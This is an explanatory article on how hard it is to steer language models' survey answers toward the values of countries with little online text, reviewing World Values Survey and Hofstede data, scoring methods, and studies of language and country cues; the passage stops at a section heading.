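# Why language models are hard to steer towards the values of societies with little online text

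## What does it mean to steer a model's values, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Some questions people ask these models have no factual answer, such as how important God is in life or whether having children is a duty towards society. When researchers ask a model such questions without further context, its answers tend to resemble those of people in a few rich Western countries. Cultural steerability is how much closer the answers move to those of a named population when the prompt includes a cue about language, country or person.

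Steering might go wrong in two ways for societies with little text online. A cue might move the model less for them than for others, or more error might remain after the cue. The second can be true even when the first is false, and telling them apart takes some care with surveys and scores.

### Where a model's default answers come from

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web, by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers called parameters. The text is full of values, though developers don't set out to teach them at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen material, often example conversations or people's ratings of competing answers. It changes the parameters, so its effects last and reach every user. Prompting means giving the model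 a text to continue, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

The main remedies change either the prompt or the model's parameters. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that only a few organisations can afford to fine-tune a model for their own culture, whereas anybody can add a sentence to a prompt.

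A model's default profile is the set of values it expresses when given no cue about country or culture. Tao and colleagues measured it in five OpenAI models by opening each survey question with "You are an average human being" or a variant such as "typical person" or "world citizen". They used ten wordings in all for every model but the oldest, and averaged the results. This method doesn't remove every cue, because the questions were in English, and Tao and colleagues list the prompt language as a possible cause of the models' Western lean.

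### The cues

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four kinds of cue side by side. Take a question about religion, and Jordan as the country:

- The language cue is the question in Arabic, with no mention of Jordan.
- The user's country comes in as a plain statement: "I am from Jordan."
- Role play is an instruction to the model: "Answer as if you are from Jordan."
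- Prediction turns the task into a forecast: "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

The last three are all country cues, and the choice among them should not change the answer to a factual question. Wedgwood and colleagues give the example of whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive. The answer is the same whether she asks, the model plays her, or a third party asks. The right behavior is much less obvious for questions about values, because a user who mentions being from Jordan has not asked for a Jordanian's answer and may not want one.

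Language is also an imprecise cue because many languages, such as Arabic, Spanish and English, are shared by societies with quite different values. Wedgwood and colleagues deal with this by comparing a model's answer in Arabic with the pooled answers of everyone interviewed in Arabic. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) instead favoured languages spoken mostly in one surveyed country, such as Hausa, Shona and Amharic. However, its prompts both used the local language and named the country, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two cues. The design of *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) can separate them, because it asked 10 models 63 questions in 11 languages, both with and without a named cultural perspective, for a total of 332,640 answers.

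A persona describes a person rather than just naming a country, and the model is meant to answer as that person would. Jian and colleagues built their personas from country and some combination of sex, age, education and income, which gave 2,420 groups across 59 countries.

### The human yardsticks

To tell whether a cue has worked, researchers need to know what people in the country think, and they usually use the World Values Survey (WVS) to find out. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started the survey in 1981. National teams repeat it about every five years, mostly by interviewing a representative sample of adults face to face. They aim for an effective sample of 1,200 in most countries and 1,500 in very large ones. Most recent work on language models uses data from Wave 7, which officially ran from 2017 to 2022. Kazemi and colleagues count 259 core questions in this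 wave, on subjects including religion, ethics, migration, corruption, trust and political regimes. Respondents mostly pick a point on a scale, for instance to show how strongly they agree that having children is a duty towards society.

Researchers use only some of the survey's questions. Kazemi and colleagues kept 94, and Wedgwood and colleagues kept 101. Both groups dropped questions that make little sense to ask a program, such as those about happiness.

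Wave 7 of the World Values Survey has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. The organisers had hoped to cover 80, according to the IHSN survey catalogue. India, the world's most populous country, was added only in the final update of April 2024, using interviews from 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The gaps follow a pattern. South of the Sahara, wave 7 covers only Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. It leaves out Ghana, Tanzania and every French-speaking country in the region, including Congo. Nepal, Cambodia and Afghanistan are also missing. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and is planned to finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page.

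The surveys also make it hard to distinguish smaller groups within a country. National teams had to translate the questionnaire only into languages that at least 15% of the population speak, so speakers of smaller languages may have answered in a second language. Their answers are then combined with everyone else's in the national average. Most studies of models treat that average as "the culture", which *LLMs and Cultural Values* calls "a gross simplification". The simplification is especially severe for a country like Nigeria.

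The Inglehart-Welzel map reduces this material to two numbers per country. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important religion is in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), reflects how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. *WVS Cultural Map* also describes the shift of richer populations towards secular-rational and self-expression values as moral progress, so the map's makers do not treat all positions on it as equally good. The current version covers 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University, because it adds data from the European Values Study, a sister survey.

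A country's position on the map depends on only ten survey questions. Tao and colleagues put those questions to each model, placed its answers on the map by the same method, and used the straight-line distance between model and country as their score. This score is easy to picture, and the method lets them cover 107 countries and territories. But because it reduces ten answers to two coordinates, errors can cancel, and a model can match a country's position while answering several of the questions differently from that country.

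Geert Hofstede's dimensions are older and come from an odd place. In the 1970s Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist, analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires that employees of the computer company IBM had filled in across 40 countries. In his own account, BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, he describes failing to make sense of the answers person by person and succeeding once he compared country averages. The model now has six dimensions:

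- power distance (how a society handles inequality);
- uncertainty avoidance (its level of stress about an unknown future);
- individualism against collectivism;
- masculinity against femininity (how it divides emotional roles between the sexes);
- long-term against short-term orientation;
- indulgence against restraint.

Countries get a score on each, nominally from 0 to 100. The questions are less direct than the WVS's. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) opens by having people imagine an ideal job and rate what would matter in it, from "of utmost importance" to "of very little or no importance".

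Critics have strongly objected that IBM staff do not represent whole nations, as *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*, a statistical study of the WVS, notes. Hofstede and his collaborators reply that later studies on broader samples found several of the dimensions again. That reply is less convincing where the original data were thinnest. *Reclaiming the heterogeneity of the Arab States* recounts that the Arab figures came from 141 respondents in seven states, and that IBM then destroyed the raw data, leaving Hofstede with only a regional total. Kuwait and Egypt thus shared one set of scores. Coverage has since grown to 102 countries, according to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*. But Hofstede's official database still has no scores for Uganda, and researchers often use those of Kenya and Tanzania instead, as *Validation of the Cultural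 Values Scale (CV Scale) in Uganda* explains. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* page advises taking dimension scores "with a grain of salt". Hofstede also warned against applying them to individuals, which makes it questionable to use them to check a persona.

All three measures are weakest in roughly the same places where text is scarce. For example, nobody can calculate a model's error for Chad from wave 7 of the World Values Survey, because it surveyed no one there. The existing measurements of underrepresented societies therefore come from the better-documented ones.

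### Scoring a cue

Let B be the model's default answer to a question, R its answer with a cue, and H the answers of the people in question. Let d be a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (as far apart as possible). Wedgwood and colleagues define four quantities, given here under slightly plainer names:

- starting gap = d(B, H)
- shift = d(R, B)
- remaining gap = d(R, H)
- directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

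Shift is how far a cue moves the model's answers in any direction. Directional alignment, the more important measure, is how much closer the cue moves them to the population's answers, and it is negative if they move further away. For questions with ordered options, distance is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one set into the other (the Wasserstein distance). For unordered options, it is the share of answers that would have to change (total variation distance).

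By definition, directional alignment can never be larger than the shift, since a model cannot get closer to its target by more than it has moved. It also cannot be larger than the starting gap. If a country is already near the default profile, there is almost no room for improvement, and a low score may only reflect that small gap.

Suppose that on some question the default answer is 0.80, and that a cue for each of two countries has the following results.

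| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| People's average | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Answer with the cue | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Starting gap | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Shift | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Directional alignment | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Remaining gap | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Share of the gap closed | 80% | 50% |

Whether the model is harder to steer towards B than towards A depends on the measure. By shift and by directional alignment, B is far easier, because the answer moves 0.30 for B and 0.04 for A, all of it in the right direction. But B's remaining gap is thirty times A's, and the cue has closed a smaller share of the distance. The same answers for B would therefore count as a success in a study that reports only movement and as a failure in one that reports only the final error.

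The share of the gap closed is often a fair compromise, but when the starting gap is small, it changes sharply with small changes in the answer. Had the cued answer for A been 0.72 instead of 0.76, the share would have dropped from 80% to 40%, though no user would notice the difference. If the cue had moved the answer past the target to 0.60, A would show a sizeable shift of 0.20 but a directional alignment of −0.10.

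A model's answers can move much more than they improve. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, the prediction cue moved the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (since superseded) by 0.261 on average, but brought them only 0.073 closer to the survey answers. This narrowed the gap by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270.

Some of the remaining 0.270 probably reflects disagreement within each population rather than the model's error. The study's 21,008 responses work out to one for each combination of question, country, model and prompt, and each response is compared with a range of human answers. If half a population picks one end of a scale and half picks the other, any single answer is 0.5 away from theirs on average. No cue can remove this part of the gap, which is larger for populations that disagree more among themselves.

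Jian and colleagues avoid this by using the probability the model gives to each option letter instead of asking it for a single answer. They treat these probabilities as the model's distribution of answers and compare it with the distribution among real respondents. Their accuracy score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of how far each distribution lies from the midpoint of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the score runs from 0, when the distributions have no option in common, to 1, when they are identical. It detects differences that averages can hide. If half the people agree and half disagree, while the model always picks "neither", the averages match but the accuracy is 0. However, the score ignores the order of the options, so confusing "strongly agree" with "agree" lowers it as much as confusing "strongly agree" with "strongly disagree".

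Jian and colleagues measure evenness between countries as well as accuracy. To do this, they divide the standard deviation of the country scores by their mean. A low figure means the model performs similarly across countries, but that performance can be uniformly bad, so they report the figure next to the average.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* instead measures the correlation, across questions, between the model's answers and a country's average answers. Correlation shows whether the two rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship. It ignores any error that is the same on every question. If people average 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three questions and the model answers 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation is 1 even though every answer is off by 0.2. A cue can therefore raise the correlation without shrinking the remaining gap between the model's answers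 and people's, or shrink the gap without raising the correlation.

Kazemi and colleagues measure an error rate, which is the share of questions on which the model's answer differs from the human average by at least 50% of that average. They concede that the threshold is arbitrary, and tried others. Another problem is that the rule is stricter when the human average is low. On a ten-point scale, answering 6 where people average 4 is an error, but answering 10 where they average 8 is not, though both are off by two points.

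These scores are not interchangeable, and a ranking of countries under one need not survive under another.

### Low-resource languages and underrepresented societies

A low-resource language is one with little digital text. There is no agreed cutoff, but Kazemi and colleagues use 0.1% of websites, a share that only 38 of the world's more than 7,000 languages passed when they wrote. By August 2026 the count was 39, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), a running survey of the web. The added language was Bengali, which has well over 200 million speakers and reached 0.1% only that summer.

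A "low-resource" language can have many speakers. According to Kazemi and colleagues, Hausa, a West African language, is the mother tongue of 54 million people, or 0.67% of the world, but accounts for about 0.0001% of websites. English has about seven times as many native speakers and roughly half a million times as many websites, 49.7% of the total. Serbian, with 12 million speakers, is above the low-resource threshold at 0.2% of websites, while Hindi, with 350 million speakers, is below it.

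To capture this mismatch, they add a second measure, which divides a language's share of websites by its share of the world's native speakers. English scores 10.59 and Hausa 0.0002, and a score below 0.1 marks a language as low-resource. Both measures classify their languages the same way, although the second leaves out second-language speakers, who matter a great deal for Swahili. They prefer to present these differences as a spectrum rather than two categories. Website share is a stand-in for the amount of text in a model's training data, which developers seldom disclose.

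An underrepresented society, as distinct from an underrepresented language, is a population that the training data contain little about, whatever language it speaks. Kazemi and colleagues asked their questions about Kenya in Swahili, which has 0.0015% of websites. Wedgwood and colleagues asked theirs in English, with the same wording as for Britain and the United States. If a model does badly on Kenya in the English test, the reason cannot be its weak command of Swahili as a prompt language. It may still have learned too little about Kenyans, partly because there is little text by them in Swahili. A society can also be well described when its language is underrepresented. Icelandic is not among the 39 languages above the line, but Iceland is a rich country about which foreigners have written a great deal in English.

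## Which societies do models represent worst, and does this follow the amount of text?

The populations that language models simulate worst are mostly poorer, less connected to the internet and further from the West in their values. Many of them speak languages with little text online, and this scarcity is probably part of the explanation. Nobody has shown how large a part, because these countries also differ from the well-simulated ones in many other ways.

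Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Jian and colleagues covered 59 countries, using English prompts throughout their baseline test, but did not measure how much text exists in each country's language. Kazemi and colleagues measured the amount of text for 21 pairs of country and language, but scored the answers more crudely. Both studies gave the model a country cue and measured the error that remained. Neither compared the results with the same model's default answers, so they can show that a larger gap remains for some societies, but not that the cue moved the model less.

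### The pattern across 59 countries

Jian and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download. They took 160 questions that were asked in all 59 countries in wave 7 of the WVS and sorted them into 11 topics. Each topic counts equally in the final score, so the 42 questions on social norms together carry no more weight than the four on religion.

Every prompt starts with a short persona, such as an age range, an income level and "You are from Ethiopia." Next come three dummy questions, such as "What is 1+1?", which show the model that it should answer with a single letter, and then the survey question. The researchers scored the letter probabilities for each of the 2,420 population groups (34 to 47 per country), leaving out any group with ten or fewer respondents. A country's accuracy is the average over its groups, where 1 is a perfect match.

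| Model (number before "B": billions of parameters) | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst country |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.140 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.096 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.135 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.627 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.102 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.111 |

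The choice of model matters more here than the choice of country. The average scores of the best and worst models differ by 0.20, while no model has a gap of more than 0.14 between its best and worst countries. GLM-4-9B has the largest gap, but its score for its worst country works out at about 0.66, which is higher than the average score of seven of the other eight models. Someone simulating Iraqis would therefore do better to choose a model with high average accuracy than one whose accuracy varies little between countries.

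All nine models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading ones. Oddly, the 70-billion-parameter Llama also did no better than the 8-billion one, which may be partly due to the method. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of human survey and experiment data. Models trained to follow instructions did much better when the prompt asked for percentages ("Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%") than when researchers used the probabilities the model gave to each answer letter. Larger models did score higher when asked for percentages. Jian and colleagues checked their letter probabilities against 100 repeated answers per prompt, and the two agreed almost perfectly (0.98 on the same accuracy scale). But both of those methods have the model answer as one person, whereas asking for percentages has it estimate how a group divides. The larger models may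 therefore have had better estimates than their letter probabilities showed.

Accuracy is highest for Australia, North America and Europe, and Jian and colleagues name Egypt, Jordan and Iraq among the low scorers. They also correlated the countries' accuracy ranks with other rankings. For most models, accuracy rises with GDP per person, internet use and a country's place in the Global Innovation Index. For almost all models, it rises with the World Bank's measures of governance, such as the rule of law and control of corruption. Among Hofstede's cultural dimensions, accuracy tends to be higher where power distance is low and where individualism and indulgence are high.

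These links are closer to one finding than to several. The researchers tested each factor on its own, but rich countries also tend to have more internet users, better-rated governments and more individualist cultures.

The pattern seems to depend little on the choice of questions. When Jian and colleagues dropped any one of the 11 topics, the ranking of countries hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the full ranking). They also ran the test on another survey, the International Social Survey Programme, with questions on the environment, health, gender and national identity. This covered only 20 countries, over half of them European, but the gap between the best and worst represented countries was still 0.065 to 0.119, depending on the model. So the spread is sizeable even among a much less varied set of countries, and some of the spread across the 59 countries may have little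 to do with the divide between rich and poor.

### When simulated Iraqis answer more like Americans

Jian and colleagues compared the Iraqis and Americans simulated by GLM-4-9B, the most accurate model. In the actual survey, about 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely. The model put the figure at around 40% for both countries.

The researchers describe this as a pull towards American answers. That is only partly right for this question, because 40% is badly wrong for Americans too. The model gave nearly the same answer for both countries, and that answer happened to be closer to the American one.

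The accuracy score then widens the difference. If the question is reduced to two options, "trust completely" and everything else, the same prediction of 40% has an accuracy of 0.97 for the United States and 0.72 for Iraq, although it reflects no more knowledge of one country than of the other.

The result across all the questions is more worrying, because on more than half of them the model's answers for Iraqis were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis, even though the prompt named Iraq. This was clearest on the questions where the two populations disagree most, which is where naming the country should make the most difference.

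Some of the apparent Americanisation could instead come from vague predictions, if Iraqis agree with each other more than Americans do. A prediction that spreads its probability over several options will usually be closer to a divided population than to a near-unanimous one, whatever the two populations believe. Jian and colleagues found no consistent link between how varied a population is and how easy it is to simulate. But their measure of variety compares groups within a country, such as younger and older women, and doesn't capture how far the people inside each group agree, so their result can't rule out this explanation.

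### Error against the amount of web text

Kazemi and colleagues tested directly whether representation follows the amount of text. Their 21 pairs of language and country include English in the United States, Spanish in Peru, Hausa in Nigeria and Tajik in Tajikistan. Thirteen of the languages are used on more than 0.1% of websites, and eight on fewer. For each pair, they put their 94 WVS questions to GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models, in the local language and named the country. They averaged the answers from three runs and compared the result with the average answer of the people the WVS had interviewed in that language, 29,590 in total across the pairs. They counted a model's average as an error if it differed from the human average by at least half of the human average.

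They then plotted each error rate against the logarithm of the language's share of websites, so a tenfold increase counts the same whether it is from 0.001% to 0.01% or from 1% to 10%. This is sensible because models generally gain less and less from each extra page of text.

A straight line through the plot accounts for 72% of the variance in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, the languages with the least text had more than five times the error rate of those with the most. The two groups looked similar on most topics and differed mainly on security, ethical norms, and political culture and regimes.

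These percentages measure how well a line fits 21 points, so they do not mean that web text supplies 44% of a model's cultural knowledge. The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few points. The standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 72% for GPT-4o and 43% to 88% for GPT-4-turbo.

The link is weaker in the newer model, but this is only partly an improvement. From GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o, the gap in error rates between low-resource and high-resource languages shrank by about 10 percentage points, partly because error rates rose for high-resource languages, particularly American English.

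Hindi and Swahili have much lower error rates than their web shares would predict. Only 0.04% of websites are in Hindi, and far fewer are in Swahili. Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because English is widely used in India and Kenya, so people there also describe their societies in English. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because English is also an official language in Nigeria and Zimbabwe, which were among the four countries with the largest errors.

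Another possibility is that website share is a poor guide to how well a model handles Swahili. Kazemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where the model got 78.5% right in Swahili and 85.5% in English. That difference is small given that English has about 30,000 times as many websites.

The exceptions at the other end are English, German and Japanese, on which the model does even better than their large web shares predict. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave the model additional training on these languages. They also found that the correlation between the amount of text and the model's error weakens when English, Spanish and Portuguese are excluded, and infer that the United States, Peru and Brazil benefit from text written in other countries that share their languages. They may be right, but English is also the most extreme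 point on the plot, with more than eight times the web share of any other language, and removing an extreme point often weakens a correlation by itself.

### A stricter test for societies that disapprove

The error measure has a more serious problem than its arbitrary cutoff: it is stricter where the human average is low.

This matters most for moral questions. Fourteen of the 94 items ask how justifiable something is, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). Some, such as stealing or taking a bribe, get low averages nearly everywhere, so the rule is about equally strict for every country. But societies differ sharply on abortion, divorce, sex before marriage, suicide and euthanasia.

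Suppose people in one country rate the acceptability of sex before marriage at 2 on average, people in another rate it at 6, and the model answers 4 for both. The model is two points too permissive for the first country, which counts as an error, and two points too strict for the second, which does not.

Low averages on these questions are typical of very religious societies, and several of the low-resource languages in the sample are spoken in such societies, including Hausa in Nigeria and Amharic in Ethiopia. The scoring rule is therefore stricter for many of the populations that have little text. Ethical norms are also one of the three topics on which low-resource languages had clearly higher error rates. Those higher rates could arise because the models had too little information about these societies, or because they had equally little about every society and the stricter scoring produced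 the difference.

The numbering of the scale affects the result, though it shouldn't. If the survey had used 1 for "always justifiable" and 10 for "never", people's average of 2 would become 9 and the model's 4 would become 7. The same disagreement would then be an error of 22% and pass. The problem also affects seventeen items about confidence in institutions such as churches, courts and the police, which the WVS numbers from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("none at all"). The model is therefore allowed a smaller error for populations that trust their institutions more.

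Kazemi and colleagues tried other cutoffs, but this doesn't help because each is still a percentage of the human average. At 10%, nearly every language has a high error rate and the link with the amount of text is weak. The link is strongest at around 60%. An earlier version of the study converted every question to a ten-point scale and used a fixed margin of three points. The researchers reasonably abandoned this because the error rate depended on the kind of scale a question had originally used, but the replacement introduced a new distortion. Measuring distance relative to the length of each scale would have avoided both problems.

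The ratio of five to one does not reliably measure how much worse the models are, because some unknown part of it comes from the scoring. The direction of the result is better supported. Jian and colleagues used a score without this flaw and also found better results for richer and better-connected countries. The scoring alone also can't explain why the link with text was weaker for GPT-4o than for GPT-4-turbo, because both models were tested with the same questions, human averages and scoring rule.

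### What else varies with the amount of text

Even with a perfect score, a correlation with the amount of web text would be hard to interpret. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that they did not control for GDP per person or cultural similarity to wealthy countries.

Wealth is the most obvious alternative explanation. Rich countries produce more web pages per speaker, but foreigners also write more about them, and companies have more reason to test and improve their products there. The three languages with lower error rates than predicted, English, German and Japanese, belong to three of the four richest countries in the sample (the other is South Korea). This is consistent with wealth having an effect in addition to any effect of text. The result for Indonesian, the language of a poorer country, also fits this pattern. Indonesian has 1.2% of websites, more than twice the share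 of Greek, yet in the abandoned version of the study it tied for the highest error rate of any high-resource language.

A count of Swahili websites understates how much Kenyans have written, because it leaves out their writing in English. For Arab countries, the amount of text in the language can instead be misleadingly large. Arabic is well above the 0.1% threshold, so by the usual definition Egypt, Jordan and Iraq don't have a low-resource language, yet they are among the low scorers in the 59-country test. Some twenty countries share this text, and it may contain little that is specifically about Iraqis. Kazemi and colleagues included no Arabic-speaking population, so their line does not cover this region.

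For steering, the most important alternative explanation is a society's distance from the model's default profile. The rich Western countries closest to that default also have a great deal of text. If a cue closed exactly half of the gap for every population, a society that started six times as far from the default as another would end up with six times the error, even though the cue worked equally well for both. Errors would then tend to be larger for societies with less web text, just as we would expect if scarce text were the cause. Training text may well have set the default, but this would depend on whose text dominates the total, and adding Hausa pages might do little to change it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the model's answers both with and without a cue.

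Censorship also affects how well a country's online text reflects what its people think. Kazemi and colleagues left out Mandarin, partly because the Chinese survey omitted too many questions and partly because they consider China's online text too distorted by state control to reflect public opinion. In their earlier analysis, Mandarin had a much higher error rate than its web share predicted. Leaving it out is defensible, but it removes a case that poorly fitted the theory that errors follow the amount of text. The same objection applies to some degree to countries they kept, such as Iran, Vietnam and Tajikistan. The researchers note that three of the four countries with the largest errors (Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan) score below 50 out of 100 for internet freedom. In such places, people may tell an interviewer things they would not post online.

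*Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT simulates people better in English-speaking, two-party democracies than in other settings, and worse under authoritarian rule. But its comparison of public opinion sets American survey data against Chinese data. The two countries differ in language, party system and censorship, and any of these could be responsible.

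Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the theory, that more text makes a model better at a language and therefore more knowledgeable about its speakers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested the link between language skill and cultural knowledge in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They had models imagine a survey of ten random people on topics from the WVS and its European sister survey. They compared the share in favour of each topic with the real share, and related the match to the model's scores on language benchmarks. In Google's Gemma models, better language scores went with a better cultural match in all four languages. In OpenAI's models, the relationship outside English was either negative or too weak to distinguish from zero. Whether a model gave similar answers when asked about the same topic again predicted the match better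 than language skill did. None of the four is a low-resource language, so the finding is weak evidence about Hausa, where a model may not understand the question. It does suggest that once a model speaks a language well, becoming more fluent does not necessarily bring its answers closer to local values.

### Newer models and other surveys

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between model error and the amount of web text on a model newer than GPT-4o. Nobody seems to have repeated it with the Arab Barometer either, which would be the natural way to check the poor results for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. The closest work is the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, which includes Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, the main regional surveys of public opinion in Africa and Latin America.

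The score is 100 if a model predicts exactly how people's answers divide, and 0 if it does no better than assuming an even split between the options. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, meaning they were less accurate than an even split. Unexpectedly, Afrobarometer was among the datasets the models predicted best, along with a collection of American opinion surveys. The models did much worse on moral dilemmas and gambles.

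This result isn't strong evidence that models represent African societies well. For the main test, Hu and colleagues pooled the answers of everyone in each survey, and the Afrobarometer round they used covers 39 countries. Predicting a continental average is easier than predicting the answers of a single country such as Ethiopia, because overestimates for some countries can cancel out underestimates for others. All the questions were also in English, so the test didn't measure how well models work in low-resource languages.

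*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated respondents with a representative survey of Chileans. Several models reached over 90% accuracy on questions about trust, but results varied widely between questions. Chile is fairly rich, and Spanish is one of the best-documented languages in the world, so the study tests a middling case.

Hu and colleagues' benchmark also includes a test that bears more directly on underrepresented societies. The models had to predict how particular groups answered the questions on which groups differ most. Specifying a gender or an age lowered accuracy by only one to two points compared with predicting the general population's answers. Specifying how religious people are lowered it by almost ten points, more than any other trait tested.

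## Does asking in the local language bring answers closer to local values?

Asking a model about values in a different language reliably changes its answers. When the local language has plenty of text, asking in it usually brings the answers a little closer to what local people say, though naming the country in an English prompt tends to work at least as well. Researchers have run far fewer tests in languages with little text, and the results conflict.

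There is good reason to expect that asking in the local language brings answers closer to local values. For example, Danes write most of the text in Danish, while outsiders write much of the English text about Denmark. If what a model learns from Danish text stays partly separate from what it learns from English text, a question in Danish should draw more on Danes' own views. But developers do most of their fine-tuning in English, and the values a model learns at that stage might carry over into every language it uses.

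### Early tests

*LLMs and Cultural Values* describes a 2023 study in which Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein tested three small multilingual models in 13 languages. The models filled in blanks rather than holding conversations, so the researchers turned survey questions into statements, such as one about having enough time for home life, and let the model complete them with "important" or "unimportant". The answers differed between languages, but the differences did not match those between the languages' speakers in Hofstede's data and the World Values Survey.

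Durmus and colleagues got a similar result that year with Claude, a much more capable model made by Anthropic. They translated survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports that this did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of speakers of these languages.

Other early results were more mixed. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT generally matched a country's values better when asked in that country's language than in English. Kharchenko and colleagues (2024) had five models give advice in dozens of languages and compared the advice with Hofstede's scores. The match was statistically significant only for GPT-4o on individualism in high-resource languages.

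In the terms of the scores described earlier, these tests mostly found a shift without much directional alignment.

### Language compared with naming the country

The ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* were among the leading ones of late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The study paired 11 countries with 11 languages and put each question to the models in several ways:

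- in the local language, with an instruction to reply as "a human";
- in the local language, with an instruction to reply as, say, an Iranian person;
- in English, with the same instruction to reply as an Iranian person.

Without the instruction to reply as a human, the models sometimes answered as machines. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI doesn't need leisure. The researchers therefore left the version without this instruction out of their main analysis. Most earlier studies had asked their questions without it, so some of the differences they found between languages may have come from the model switching between answering as a human and answering as an AI.

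Changing the language changed the answers about as much as changing the named country did. On the WVS questions, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the 11 countries' answers divided by their mean) averaged 0.16 when only the language changed and 0.18 when only the named country changed. Among real people it was 0.21.

However, much of this variation did not match the differences between people in these countries. People differed most on whether homosexuality is justifiable (0.59), but the models' answers barely varied between languages (0.10) because they rated it as highly justifiable in nearly every language. People differed much less on whether it is important to know about science in daily life (0.22), but the models' answers varied almost twice as much (0.42). The models were also least consistent on this question when asked it repeatedly, so some of the variation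 is probably noise. Some may also come from uneven translation.

To measure alignment, the researchers correlated each model's answers on 23 WVS questions with the average answers of people in the target country.

| Prompt | Average correlation | India | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Local language and nationality | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| English and nationality | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

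Naming the nationality in an English prompt brought answers closer to local values than using the local language alone, and doing both added almost nothing on average. Prompts in Russian even lowered the correlation with Russians' answers.

The average answers of Dutch, German and American people correlate strongly with one another, and the models' default answers are close to all three. A model that gave the same answers in every language would therefore score well for the Netherlands and badly for India, so the 0.84 for the Netherlands does not show that asking in Dutch brought the answers closer to Dutch values.

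India is the most interesting case because Hindi is the only one of the 11 languages below the 0.1% threshold for low-resource languages. All three correlations for India are poor, but asking in Hindi as well as specifying the nationality raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.33, whereas doing the same with Dutch lowered it for the Netherlands from 0.92 to 0.88. The local language therefore seems to have helped more where there was less text, though India's correlation remained far below that of the Netherlands. This evidence comes from only one country and 23 questions, and many Indians don't speak Hindi.

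The researchers also checked whether the models put the countries in roughly the right order on each of Hofstede's dimensions. This is a better test of steering, because a model can't pass it by giving the same Western answers everywhere. The local language did much worse here:

| Hofstede dimension | Local language only | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
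| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Across all six dimensions, the correlation averaged only 0.10 with language alone and 0.28 with language and nationality together.

On the three dimensions in the table, switching from English to the local language made the results worse, even though the prompt still named the nationality. One plausible reason is that the English prompts differ only in the word for the nationality, so any difference between the answers must come from that word or from chance. Translating the prompt changes every word, and many of the resulting differences between answers may have nothing to do with culture.

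Some models also gave fewer usable answers in languages other than English. When it wasn't told whose perspective to take, GPT-4 gave a valid answer to 91% of the questions in English but only 36% in Farsi. A score based only on valid answers doesn't reflect this difference.

### A more favourable result

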